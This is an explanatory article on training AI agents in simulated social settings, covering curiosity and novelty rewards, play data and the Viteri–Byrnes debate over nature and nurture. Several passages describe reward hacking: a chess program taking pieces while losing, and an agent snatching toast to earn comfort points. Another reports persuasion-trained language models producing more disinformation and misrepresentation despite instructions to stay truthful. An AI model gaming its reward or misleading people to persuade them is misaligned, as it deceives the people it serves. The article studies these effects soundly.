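# Training AI agents in simulated social environments: what curiosity, play and social drives contribute

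## What does it mean to train an agent in a simulated social environment?

Training an agent in a simulated social environment means putting a learning program in a computer-generated world with other characters and adjusting its behavior based on what happens there. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The other characters may be simple scripts, other learning agents, or language models playing people. Some researchers build these worlds to test theories of how infants learn. Others want AI systems that can negotiate, cooperate or hold a group conversation, skills that are hard to write down as rules.

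The idea is about as old as AI research. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and expected experimenters to try one "child machine" after another until they found a design that learned well. Researchers in developmental robotics took up this approach in earnest at the end of the twentieth century. They build theories of child development into robots and study whether the robots acquire skills step by step, through their own exploration and through contact with people.

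### A room with an infant, a caregiver and a ball

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) built a small simulated social environment in a 3D game engine. It is a closed room containing a virtual infant with two jointed arms, a caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. The caregiver follows a script, which starts with watching the infant and waiting for it to point. If the infant turns towards the pink ball and holds an arm straight out for five time steps, the caregiver fetches the ball, moves a set distance away, waits for the infant to look, and rolls the ball to the infant. If the infant never points, the caregiver keeps watching until the episode ends after 2,000 steps and the room resets. A character that responds to a young agent in this way is called a simulated caregiver, and contingency is how much its behaviour depends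 on what the infant has just done.

At each step the infant receives an observation covering the position, orientation and velocity of whatever lies within a 120-degree field of view, the posture of the infant's own body and arms, and whether an arm has hit something. The infant then takes one of 13 actions: do nothing, turn left or right, move forward or back, or rotate one of four arm joints in either direction. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. Here the policy is a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how probable each action is. The environment is everything the infant acts on and observes, including the caregiver. An environment always returns observations but doesn't have to return a score.

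The infant also has a world model, a second network that predicts what the infant will observe next, given its actions. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Doyle and colleagues used squared error, so if the model predicts that the ball will be 2 metres away and it is 2.5 metres away, the error in distance adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. The training procedure sums the squared errors for everything visible over 30 steps, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

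A reward is a score that the policy learns to raise. With an extrinsic reward, the infant would get points for something the designer specified, such as hitting a ball. The infant in this room had only an intrinsic reward, which a formula computed from its own learning and predictions. In one version, the reward was the world model's loss, so surprising events earned a high reward. Training reduced the world model's loss, while the policy steered the infant towards situations where that loss was still high. Rewards like this build in curiosity, a drive to seek experience that is new, uncertain or informative. The drive is innate in the sense that the researchers wrote it before any learning began.

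### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training an agent with rewards. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One time step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state, where it chooses again. As this repeats, a learning rule changes the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

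Sutton and Barto count the calculation of reward as part of the environment, even when it takes place inside a robot's or an animal's body, because the agent cannot change it at will. In the virtual room, reward is easier to separate from the environment because the room supplies only observations. After each episode, a function written by the researchers assigns a reward to every recorded step. The learning rule then updates the policy, training improves the world model, and the next episode starts. In the main experiment, the infant went through 20 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, over about 23 days of simulated time.

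An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward would often do badly, so the learning rule aims at the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a designer gave the infant 1 point for batting a nearby ball and 4 points for receiving a ball from the caregiver. Batting brings rewards of 1, 0, 0, so G is 1. Pointing brings rewards of 0, 0, 4, so G is 4γ². If γ is 0.9, G for pointing is 3.24, and pointing is the better choice. If γ is 0.4, G for pointing is 0.64, and the infant does better to bat the ball and ignore the caregiver. Many social acts resemble pointing, since they give up something now for a later reward that depends on what somebody else does.

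The learning rule raises whatever the designer measures. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns points for taking pieces and might find ways to take them even if it loses the game. This is called reward hacking, where the agent raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. In chess the remedy is to reward only winning, but friendship and family life offer no equally clear result to reward.

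### Prediction and imitation

Language models are first trained in a different way, on a fixed record of text that doesn't change in response to their predictions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

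Behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour, works in much the same way, but with actions instead of tokens. Somebody records what a skilled player or negotiator saw and did, and the network learns to produce the same action in the same situation. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this "inherently static" because the demonstrations do not respond to the learner. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions help determine what data it learns from. For example, an infant sees the caregiver roll a ball only if it points. A network trained on recordings of another infant would see many rolling balls, but would not learn what happens after its own clumsy attempts at pointing.

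Recorded examples still have a large advantage, because they give the learner more information than rewards do. Turing argued that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of those signals allows. He imagined a child learning a poem by guessing the words and being hit for every wrong guess. A page of text supplies a correct answer at every word, while a whole conversation may end in a single score.

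Developers can also combine these methods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write pairs of sales pitches, let simulated customers choose between them, and trained the model to reproduce the winning pitch. The model learned by imitation, but from examples produced through interaction. We therefore can't tell what changed an agent, or how, just from knowing that it trained "in a simulation".

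### Three kinds of learner

It also leaves open which part of the agent changed. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat a language-model agent's policy, π, as depending on both the model's weights, θ, and its "harness", c. The harness consists of the instructions, stored memories, skill files and control code around the model. Experience can change either or both.

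The virtual infant is a network trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. It began with no language and no knowledge of balls or people, so all its behavior had to come from its episodes in the room and its designers' choices.

Jiang and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, pretrained on a large amount of human text. They trained it further through self-play, in which a model interacts with copies of itself. The model played every participant in a conversation, such as the buyer and the seller of a car. At the end, a second language model, the judge, rated each participant on seven criteria, including reaching the goal, keeping a secret and preserving the relationship. These ratings served as the reward. Training used about 3,200 starting situations.

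A language-model agent can also learn with its weights fixed. Such an agent is a language model connected to actions, observations and usually a written memory. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. It was alone there, so the setting was not social, but the way it learned is typical. Every hour the software cleared the session and restored the island, keeping only the agent's files, chiefly a log of events and a document of knowledge and techniques. After thirty hours the agents generally beat newcomers on four measurable tasks. Deleting the notes on a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief raised performance.

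Real systems can combine these approaches. *ENGRAM* (2026) compares methods that update only weights, only memory, or both. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds an agent's tools and overall architecture to the parts that can change.

Results for one kind of learner may not hold for another, because they start with different knowledge. If the virtual infant points at balls more and more often, the cause must be its reward, its body or the room. On the island, one agent arranged ten blocks in a triangle, rolled a rock at them and called it bowling. Nothing on the island could have taught it the sport, so the knowledge came from the model's earlier training. The game is therefore poor evidence that a network not trained on human text would invent games. Similarly, the number of episodes the virtual infant needs to discover pointing doesn't predict how long a language model would take,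 because a language model can read an instruction to point and follow it immediately.

How long the agent retains what it learns may also vary. Chen and colleagues gave an agent with fixed weights 50 tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, followed by 50 in which the user had supplied everything and needless questions counted against it. One method, which rewrites part of the agent's instructions after feedback, had raised accuracy on the first set by 15.5 percentage points by the end of that block, but only 2.5 points of the gain remained after the second block. Further training of weights also causes forgetting, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions can erode a model's general abilities. But a person can open a memory file and restore a missing line, and can't do the same for a lesson spread over seven billion weights.

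### Social competence and good values

Psychologists do not fully agree on how to define social competence. In *The building blocks of social competence*, Junge, Valkenburg and colleagues (2020) adopt the psychologist Linda Rose-Krasnor's definition, effectiveness in interaction. They name five skills that underlie it (reading social cues, solving social problems, regulating emotion, communicating and empathy) and acknowledge that other researchers list different ones. *Behavioral observation of prosocial behavior and social initiative* uses a more demanding definition, the ability to balance one's own needs appropriately with those of others. *Social Competence as a Positive Youth Development Construct* goes further and includes the wish to be a responsible and caring citizen.

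Under that last definition, a villain cannot be socially competent. For judging AI agents, it is more useful to separate social competence from values. Social competence is the ability to read others, pursue goals among them and maintain good relationships. Values concern which goals an agent pursues and how much weight it gives other people's interests. A good con artist reads his victims accurately, gets what he wants and may stay on friendly terms with them for years, so he is highly competent even though his values are bad. Empathy involves both, since recognising that someone is in distress is a skill, while caring about it is closer to a value.

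Evidence from children partly supports the separation. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) reports an experiment in which researchers taught three-year-olds about mental states such as beliefs. The children had been unable to lie before the training, but afterwards they began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Children taught about physical concepts instead were significantly less inclined to lie. Teaching children to understand others can therefore also teach them to mislead. The psychologist J. Sutton and colleagues argued in *Social cognition and bullying* (1999) that a bully may be a cold and expert manipulator rather than the stereotypical oaf without social skills. But according to *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children*, some studies find that bullies understand other minds better than their peers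 do, while others find that they understand them worse, particularly at preschool age. So skilled manipulators exist, but aggression often goes with poor understanding of other minds.

Training a language model to be more persuasive can also make it produce more harmful content. El and Zou trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models generally became more persuasive, and in a test with real people the trained version of one model won 520 of 925 comparisons of product descriptions. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation also increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models were told to stay truthful. For one model on the social-media task, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell on the same task, so training for persuasion does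 not always increase disinformation. Persuading strangers is also only part of social competence. The simulated audiences read a message, made a choice and never came back, so a false claim could not reduce the model's later reward.

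## What does an agent learn from its surroundings if no reward is defined?

Without a reward, an agent learns nothing from its surroundings unless the designer supplies another rule for how events change it. The rule might be to reduce prediction error, copy somebody or write notes, and what the agent learns from the same events depends on which rule it follows. The researchers Scott Viteri and Steven Byrnes debated how much this matters in the comments on Viteri's essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs*.

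Viteri imagines an AI whose childhood resembles a human one in every way that matters, with a loving mother, other children to play with and a wider society to join. He thinks nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI, though he expects most AI alignment researchers to predict that this childhood would produce an alien mind. By nurture he means the training data and procedure, and by nature he means transistors, the transformer (the network design behind language models) and gradient descent (the method that adjusts weights a little at a time to reduce the loss). He holds this view mainly because few designs for a mind work well, so capable minds should end up alike whatever they are made of. The most competent AI systems already share nearly the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to form the same internal features, such as curve detectors. He also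 extends the argument to values, which is more disputed.

Byrnes replied that an environment is not training data until somebody also specifies "how to turn situations into losses or rewards".

### The rock, the chess player and the child who wants to play

Byrnes first gave the example of a rock, which just sits there even if it is raised in a loving human family. When Viteri replied that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes described one that wanders around the house at random until it finds a chess set, then spends the next ten years playing against itself with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess through self-play. It has the same house and loving family as a human child, but it only learns to judge which chess positions are strong.

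Viteri says the chess player is less of an AI than the language model GPT-4. He compares AI to life, which can sustain itself in many environments, and the chess player would be helpless in most of them. Byrnes finds this circular because it builds human-like traits into the definition of AI. Byrnes is right on the narrow question, because the child and the chess player have the same surroundings, so the difference in what they learn must come from inside them. Viteri's definition rules out the chess player, but a programmer couldn't use it to work out what to build instead.

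The same problem comes up with play. Viteri's imagined AI "has to learn to play well with peers", but Byrnes pointed out that hardly anybody forces children to play with each other. Children want to play because their brains, like those of many other animals, contain a play drive. Somebody would have to build that drive into an AI for its childhood to be human-like. Viteri replied that play evolved because it is useful, and that playing with other language models would also be useful to an AI trained to predict text. But usefulness explains why evolution favoured animals that like to play. A model trained only to predict text produces a word because it is likely, whether or not it is useful.

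Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about what counts as nature and what counts as nurture. Viteri counts the whole training procedure, including the loss, as nurture. Byrnes counts the loss or reward as nature because it corresponds to the motivations a child is born with. Viteri accepted that the programmer has to put something in, and he added this part of the exchange to his essay, but he thinks it can be quite little. In his view, the programmer shapes the loop in which the AI interacts with its environment and leaves the actions to the AI. He considers Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, too heavy-handed.

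### One breakfast, five ways of learning from it

Suppose an agent lives with a simulated family. At breakfast its little brother drops his toast and cries. The agent offers him a spoon, but he keeps crying. The older sister gives him half of her toast and he stops crying. Their mother says, "That was kind." A log records everything the agent observed and did.

Training with a next-token loss makes the agent better at predicting the log. If it gives "kind" a probability of 0.1 after "That was", its loss on that word is 2.30. An update that raises the probability to 0.2 cuts the loss to 1.61. The agent learns that dropped toast leads to crying and that mothers praise sharing. If the log includes the agent's own actions, the agent also becomes more likely to predict its useless action with the spoon, because the loss counts every word equally.

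Byrnes described a similar agent that learns to predict video from a camera in a family home. The mother says "How are", presses a button, and the AI completes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?". The AI would say "I'm hungry" in situations where people usually say it, not because it was hungry itself. Adding an internal hunger signal wouldn't change this, because the AI would learn to ignore anything that doesn't improve its predictions of the video. If the mother brought food whenever the signal came on, the AI would use the signal to predict her arrival, but it would still have no reason to ask for food.

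To train an agent by imitation, the designer must choose someone for it to copy. If the designer chooses the sister, training makes the agent more likely to share its toast when its brother cries. Training uses only her action, not the brother's relief or the mother's praise, so the agent would have learned to pinch him if she had done that instead.

With an extrinsic reward, the designer might give the agent 1 point whenever somebody stops crying within a minute of its action. The agent's action with the spoon earned 0. If its actions in such situations had been earning 0.4 on average, this one did worse than usual, so the learning rule makes it less likely next time. The agent earns nothing when the sister succeeds by sharing, so it has to discover sharing through its own actions. It may also learn to hack the reward by snatching the toast and giving it back, which earns a point every time.

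An agent with an intrinsic reward for surprise can receive a larger reward for failing to comfort its brother than for succeeding. If its world model gave a probability of 0.7 that the spoon would stop the crying, the reward, measured as squared prediction error, is 0.49 when the spoon fails and would have been 0.09 had it worked. After the failure, the world model lowers its estimate, while the policy becomes more likely to offer spoons until their failure is no longer surprising. The agent becomes interested in crying, but nothing in the reward makes it prefer stopping the crying to causing it.

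Even without an update to its weights, a language model could behave sensibly for the rest of breakfast, because the morning's events remain in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Once the software clears that text, the agent retains nothing from the morning.

### Learning from notes

An agent can keep what it learned if it writes it in a file that isn't erased when its context is cleared, as the fixed-weight agents on the island did with their notes. The agent writes that toast works and spoons don't, reads the note the next morning, and shares.

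People disagree about how much a model can learn from such notes. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, imagines developers training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not build on what it read. A person who studies such a book for weeks comes to understand the later chapters because her brain changes, but the model's weights stay fixed, so it reads both the textbook and its own notes "with fresh eyes" each time it produces a word. A commenter replied that a model can work out an idea, write a clear explanation and start its next step from there, and that reinforcement learning could improve these explanations. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is also optimistic, predicting that models will make steadily better use of memory files as they become more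 intelligent.

Nobody had run Byrnes's experiment when he described it. The dispute matters less for the breakfast example than it seems to. A pretrained language model already has the concepts of brothers, toast and comfort, so it can learn what works in this family from one line, which a network starting from random weights could not understand.

### Would a predictor keep its family predictable?

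Viteri agreed that a model that only finishes its mother's sentences would be odd, and proposed a different loop. At each step the model receives text in a section marked Observation, then writes a State, summarizing its situation, and an Action. When the next observation arrives, the software opens a fresh context window containing only the previous state. The model predicts the observation from that state, and training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. If the mother says "How are you doing, my sweet child?", the model learns to predict the question and then chooses its own answer.

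He also expected this training to lead the model to act in ways that made its surroundings more predictable, because gradient descent changes a model less when its predictions are already good. Byrnes agreed with another commenter, tailcalled, that prediction training doesn't do this. As a test case, Byrnes asked what a model would predict after "A" if 99.9% of its training strings were "AB" followed by ten random characters and 0.1% were an A followed only by Cs.

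Training produces a model that predicts B after "A", as Byrnes said, even though the rest of the string is much easier to predict after "AC". With 26 equally likely letters, each of the ten random characters after "AB" adds about 3.26 to the loss, or about 33 in total, while the string of Cs adds almost nothing. But the strings are already written, so predicting C doesn't turn an AB string into an AC string. It only raises the loss on that character. A model that gives B its true probability of 0.999 has an average loss there of about 0.008, compared with about 6.9 for a model that gives 0.999 to C.

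Viteri conceded the point for ordinary text prediction, but said that his loop is different because it separates actions from observations. He is right that an action in the loop can change what comes next. But the loss measures how well the model predicted the observation that arrived, and gradient descent treats that observation as given. It does not account for how a different action would have led to an observation that was easier to predict. Viteri said that the effect would be indirect, that he might be wrong about it, and that his essay didn't depend on it.

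In an experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a learner forecasts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for both on any single step is 0. But a forecast above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so its total error is lower even though its forecasts of the second number are worse.

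Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never learned the trick, because each update pulled the forecast back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned the trick, although the loss was unchanged, because selection favoured learners that happened to make their own later task easier. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made the readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. Similar behaviour also appeared without selection. In a related test, a standard reinforcement-learning method meant to maximise only the immediate reward gave up some of that reward for a later benefit in three runs out of five.

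So Viteri's prediction is probably wrong for one simulated child trained by gradient descent. It becomes much more plausible if a developer trains twenty of them and keeps copying those with the lowest prediction error.

Such an agent might not behave well around others. Tailcalled asked whether the simplest way to make the world predictable would be to break one's own sensors, which children don't do. Viteri asked in return whether language models learn to break their sensors. They don't, but ordinary language models have no sensors to break, and their training wouldn't favour doing so.

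A better test is to reward predictability directly. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) gave agents a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of their current state, estimated from the states they had already seen in the episode. With no other reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and keep a simulated human body from falling over. All of these worlds become more disorderly if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues note that in a quiet world the agent may find a trivial solution. In a simulated family, much of the disorder comes from the other people, so an agent with this reward could learn to calm its brother or just to stay away from everyone.

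### What remains of the loop

Researchers have since made parts of Viteri's loop work. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to write the summary. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning. The software then removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Its reward is

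R = ln p(answer | its reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | the original model's reasoning)

where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The model earns more when its own notes make the right answer likelier. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. The questions and answers came from a fixed dataset, though, so nothing the model wrote could change what it would observe next. Viteri and colleagues also needed a reward to train the writing, because gradients cannot pass directly through a choice of words.

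Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the model act. They began with recordings of an expert using websites and other tools. At each point in a recording, the model proposed several actions of its own, carried them out and saw what happened. If it entered an invalid date while booking a flight, for example, it got an error message. It then trained on the loss

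L = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

summed over all these trials, and afterwards on copying the expert's actions. The combination beat imitation alone across eight environments, and no step required a reward. Prediction did teach the agent something useful about its surroundings, then, but the expert's recordings still supplied the direction. Without them, the agent would have known what an invalid date does and had no reason to avoid one.

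### The kindergarten phase

Viteri also proposed a group version of the loop, called the kindergarten phase. Several language models exchange messages, so that one model's action is another's observation, while each trains on its own stream of text from the internet. The streams have to overlap in content. If one model reads the weather reports for a town and another reads its local newspaper, the first can help the second predict a story about a flood. Viteri expects a model that lies or rambles to lose its partners, and with them the information that would have lowered its loss. This should favour honest and efficient communication.

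One strength of the proposal is that a model that relies on a false report will predict its next text badly, which gives it evidence against the sender. El and Zou's simulated customers had no such evidence. But the loss on internet text only changes the model's predictions. It doesn't train the model to stop answering a liar, or reward the liar for reforming. For liars to lose partners, the designer would have to add a rule for choosing partners, or select among whole models as Krueger and colleagues did. Viteri only sketched the set-up, with models that were not being trained at the time.

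Byrnes had two other objections. The models come to kindergarten already trained on vast amounts of human writing, which no child has read, so their human-like behaviour might just be imitation. And people can create a language that nobody around them speaks, as the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language did, whereas a predictor can't learn grammar from data that contains none. Viteri thought that networks with no human text could still invent a language. He would first train them on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the zeros of polynomials, and then let them communicate. His final, narrower claim was that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. This is hard to test because he didn't say what that level is or how to measure "matters more".

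### Play as a recording

Robotics researchers use "play" for both data and behaviour, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, with no set task and no labels for what they were trying to do. The method takes a stretch of play, treats a state the robot reached as the goal, and trains a network to reproduce the actions that led there. Since there are many ways to reach the same state, the network also learns a compact code, or "latent plan", for the way the person did it. The trained policy can pursue a goal on request, but the robot learned it by imitating people's play rather than by playing itself.

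What an agent can learn from recorded play again depends on the learning rule. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForceWAM*, recorded a robot pressing, sliding and releasing objects with no task to complete. Copying those actions would not teach the robot to flip a box or put a ring on a pole, so they trained two networks. The first learned what a good attempt should look and feel like, using only successful demonstrations. The second used both demonstrations and play to learn which action produces a given change in the image and in the forces on the robot. Adding play to the second network's data raised success rates by 15 to 45 percentage points.

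Whatever the learning rule, a recording can't respond to the learner, and small mistakes add up. If a policy copies a demonstrator and makes a mistake on 1% of its actions, its chance of getting through 100 actions without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of attempts, it may end up in a situation the demonstrator never faced, with no example of how to recover. An agent that acts while it learns can practise recovering, and its actions also change the data it learns from. An agent that grabs toast will make its siblings wary and learn how wary siblings behave, while one that shares will collect different data from the same family.

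Some robots now generate their own play. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), one model uses a view of the table to propose an action, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a second model attempts it. The system can run for up to eight hours without supervision. Yin and colleagues trained video-predicting world models on six hours each of human demonstrations, human play and robot play, then measured how far the predicted images were from the real ones. For missed grasps, the error was 0.080 with demonstrations, 0.071 with human play and 0.066 with robot play. Demonstrations mostly show successes, so they contain little information about failures. In *Tether* (2026), a robot also generates its own practice, but it imitates only the attempts that a vision-language model identifies as successful, so this filter functions much like a reward.

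In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) use recordings of human play to train a robot to play alone. A policy learns by imitation from minutes of recorded play, in which a person wearing a sensor glove handles a cube through a robot hand. The policy then plays in a similar way by itself for hours, while a world model trains on the results. As this solo play grew from about half an hour to five hours, the world model's average error in predicting the cube's rotation fell from 35.0 to 28.4 degrees. The robot is given a goal only at the end. The play policy then generates 1,024 short sequences of movement, the world model predicts where each would leave the cube, and the controller picks the best. On the real hand, random turning at the same speed brought the cube within about 34 degrees of the target in 11.4% of trials, compared with 38.3% for the play policy alone and 90.0% for the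 play policy with planning. He and colleagues call their hardware results provisional.

An agent can keep up something like play without being rewarded for it, as the hand did for hours. But its way of playing came from a person and stayed fixed. He and colleagues preferred this approach to curiosity because a reward for novelty doesn't by itself produce the steady, coordinated contact needed to handle an object. The drawback is that the hand kept making the movements people had shown it, whether or not the world model could still learn anything from them.

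## How can curiosity be turned into a reward?

A curiosity reward is meant to steer an agent towards whatever it can still learn from, so the reward for an activity changes as the agent learns. The robot hand had nothing to steer it in this way. Researchers have proposed several formulas for the reward, and the same agent can end up in different parts of the same room depending on which one is used.

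Suppose an infant agent shares a room with a ball, a screen and a caregiver. The ball always rolls back when the infant pushes it. The screen keeps showing new tosses of a fair coin, whatever the infant does. The caregiver responds 90% of the time when the infant points and never when it doesn't. At the start, the infant's world model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the ball rolling back when pushed, to the coin landing heads and to the caregiver responding when the infant points. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error of each prediction is 0.5² = 0.25.

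With enough experience, the model learns the true probabilities. The error for the ball falls to 0, while the error for the screen stays at 0.25 because a fair coin is unpredictable. For the caregiver, the model's probability rises to 0.9, so the error is 0.1² = 0.01 when she responds and 0.9² = 0.81 when she doesn't. The average error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

### Prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its world model's errors. In this room, the reward at first gives the infant no reason to favour anything. Later the infant gets nothing from the ball, 0.09 per attempt from the caregiver and still 0.25 from the screen, so it settles on watching the screen's coin tosses. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching static on a television.

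*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why predictions go wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Which reason applies can also depend on what the agent notices. If the caregiver ignores pointing only when her back is turned, an infant that learns to check which way she is facing can reduce its prediction error from 0.09 to 0.

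Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to remove irrelevant randomness before measuring the error. They gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will appear in an image, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would stay curious about leaves forever. Their method trains one network to look at the situation before and after an action and work out which action the agent took. For this, the network only needs to encode features that the agent's actions influence. Another network predicts those features, and the reward is

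r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is the list of features of the next situation, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, and η (eta) is a constant that sets the size of the reward. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. Since the infant's actions don't affect the coin, the features can leave it out, and the screen stops paying.

With no other reward, an agent trained this way crossed a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster. In the video game *Doom*, an agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. The choice of features matters a good deal. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compares four kinds, including raw pixels and random features, with prediction error as the only reward.

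The fix is incomplete. If the infant had a button that tossed the coin, a change on the screen would help show whether it had pressed the button, so training would again encourage the features to include the coin. The method may also discard too much in a social setting. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover things that affect the agent but that it can't control, such as a vehicle driven by another agent. Training a network only to recognise the agent's own actions does little to make it encode such things. An infant with this reward might take no interest in a conversation between its mother and sister, because its own actions didn't affect what they said.

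### Novelty

A designer can instead reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. In a small world, counting visits is enough. One common formula gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a situation, so the first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 0.1. Counting fails with images because an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

Burda and colleagues replaced the count with another kind of prediction error. A network with random weights that never change turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x), which has no meaning. A predictor network, trained on what the agent has seen, learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward:

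r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

This method is called random network distillation. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The error on new images of that digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of it.

The screen in the infant's room shows only two pictures, heads and tails. Suppose the random network outputs 0.7 for heads and −0.2 for tails, while the predictor starts at 0 for both. The reward is the squared error, so heads earns 0.49 and tails earns 0.04. After enough tosses, the predictor's outputs match the random network's and neither picture earns a reward, even though the infant still can't tell which will come next. The method avoids the noisy TV problem because the reward doesn't depend on predicting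 the toss.

The same numbers show a weakness in the method, because heads and tails were equally new but the reward for heads was twelve times as large. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) counts such uneven rewards at the start of training among the method's main defects, along with inconsistent rewards after many updates. It proposes replacing the single target network with a random distribution of them.

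Even so, Burda and colleagues got good results in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. Agents that never saw the score consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21. Their scores rose for a while because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys, which earn points. But the agents had no incentive to keep using an object once its effects had become familiar, so the scores didn't stay high.

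Agents found more rooms when the sum of future rewards continued into the next game instead of stopping at "game over". If the sum stops there, an agent has good reason to avoid a risky jump towards an unseen room. Agents also did better with a discount rate of 0.999 than with 0.99. A discovery 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99.

In the infant's room, the main shortcoming of novelty as a reward is that it depends on what the infant sees and not on what it did beforehand. Once the sight of the approaching caregiver is familiar, it brings no reward, even if the infant hasn't yet learned that pointing makes her come.

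### Disagreement and information gain

Another way round the noisy TV is to train several world models at once and reward the agent for situations in which their predictions differ. Deepak Pathak and others used such a group, called an ensemble, in 2019. For K models that give an event the probabilities p₁ to p_K, with a mean of p̄, a simple version of the reward is the variance:

r = (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

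Suppose five models start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for each of the three events. The variance is 0.02 for each event. After learning, all five assign a probability of 1 to the ball, 0.5 to the coin and 0.9 to the caregiver. The models now agree on every event, so the reward is 0, even at the screen, where each model's prediction is still off by 0.5 on every toss.

But the models can agree and still be wrong. If all five had started at exactly 0.5 for the caregiver, the reward for pointing would have been 0, and the infant might never have found out that she responds. Chance can also make the models disagree, because those trained on different small samples of coin tosses will give different probabilities for a while. The screen is then attractive until they have been trained on more tosses. Training five models also takes more computation than training one. Burda and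 colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, the error in random network distillation estimates an ensemble's variance using only two networks.

Disagreement is a stand-in for information gain, the amount an observation tells the agent about how its world works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner

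average surprise = information gain + noise

where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and an event with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprise.

Suppose the infant already knows that the coin is fair. It considers it equally likely that the ball always returns or never does, and equally likely that the caregiver responds to 90% or 10% of pointing. Each event still has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 1 bit. The ball's bit is all information, because one push shows which possibility is true, while the screen's bit is all noise. The caregiver's bit divides into about 0.53 bits of information and 0.47 bits of noise. After learning, only the noise remains, and a reward for surprise continues to reward it.

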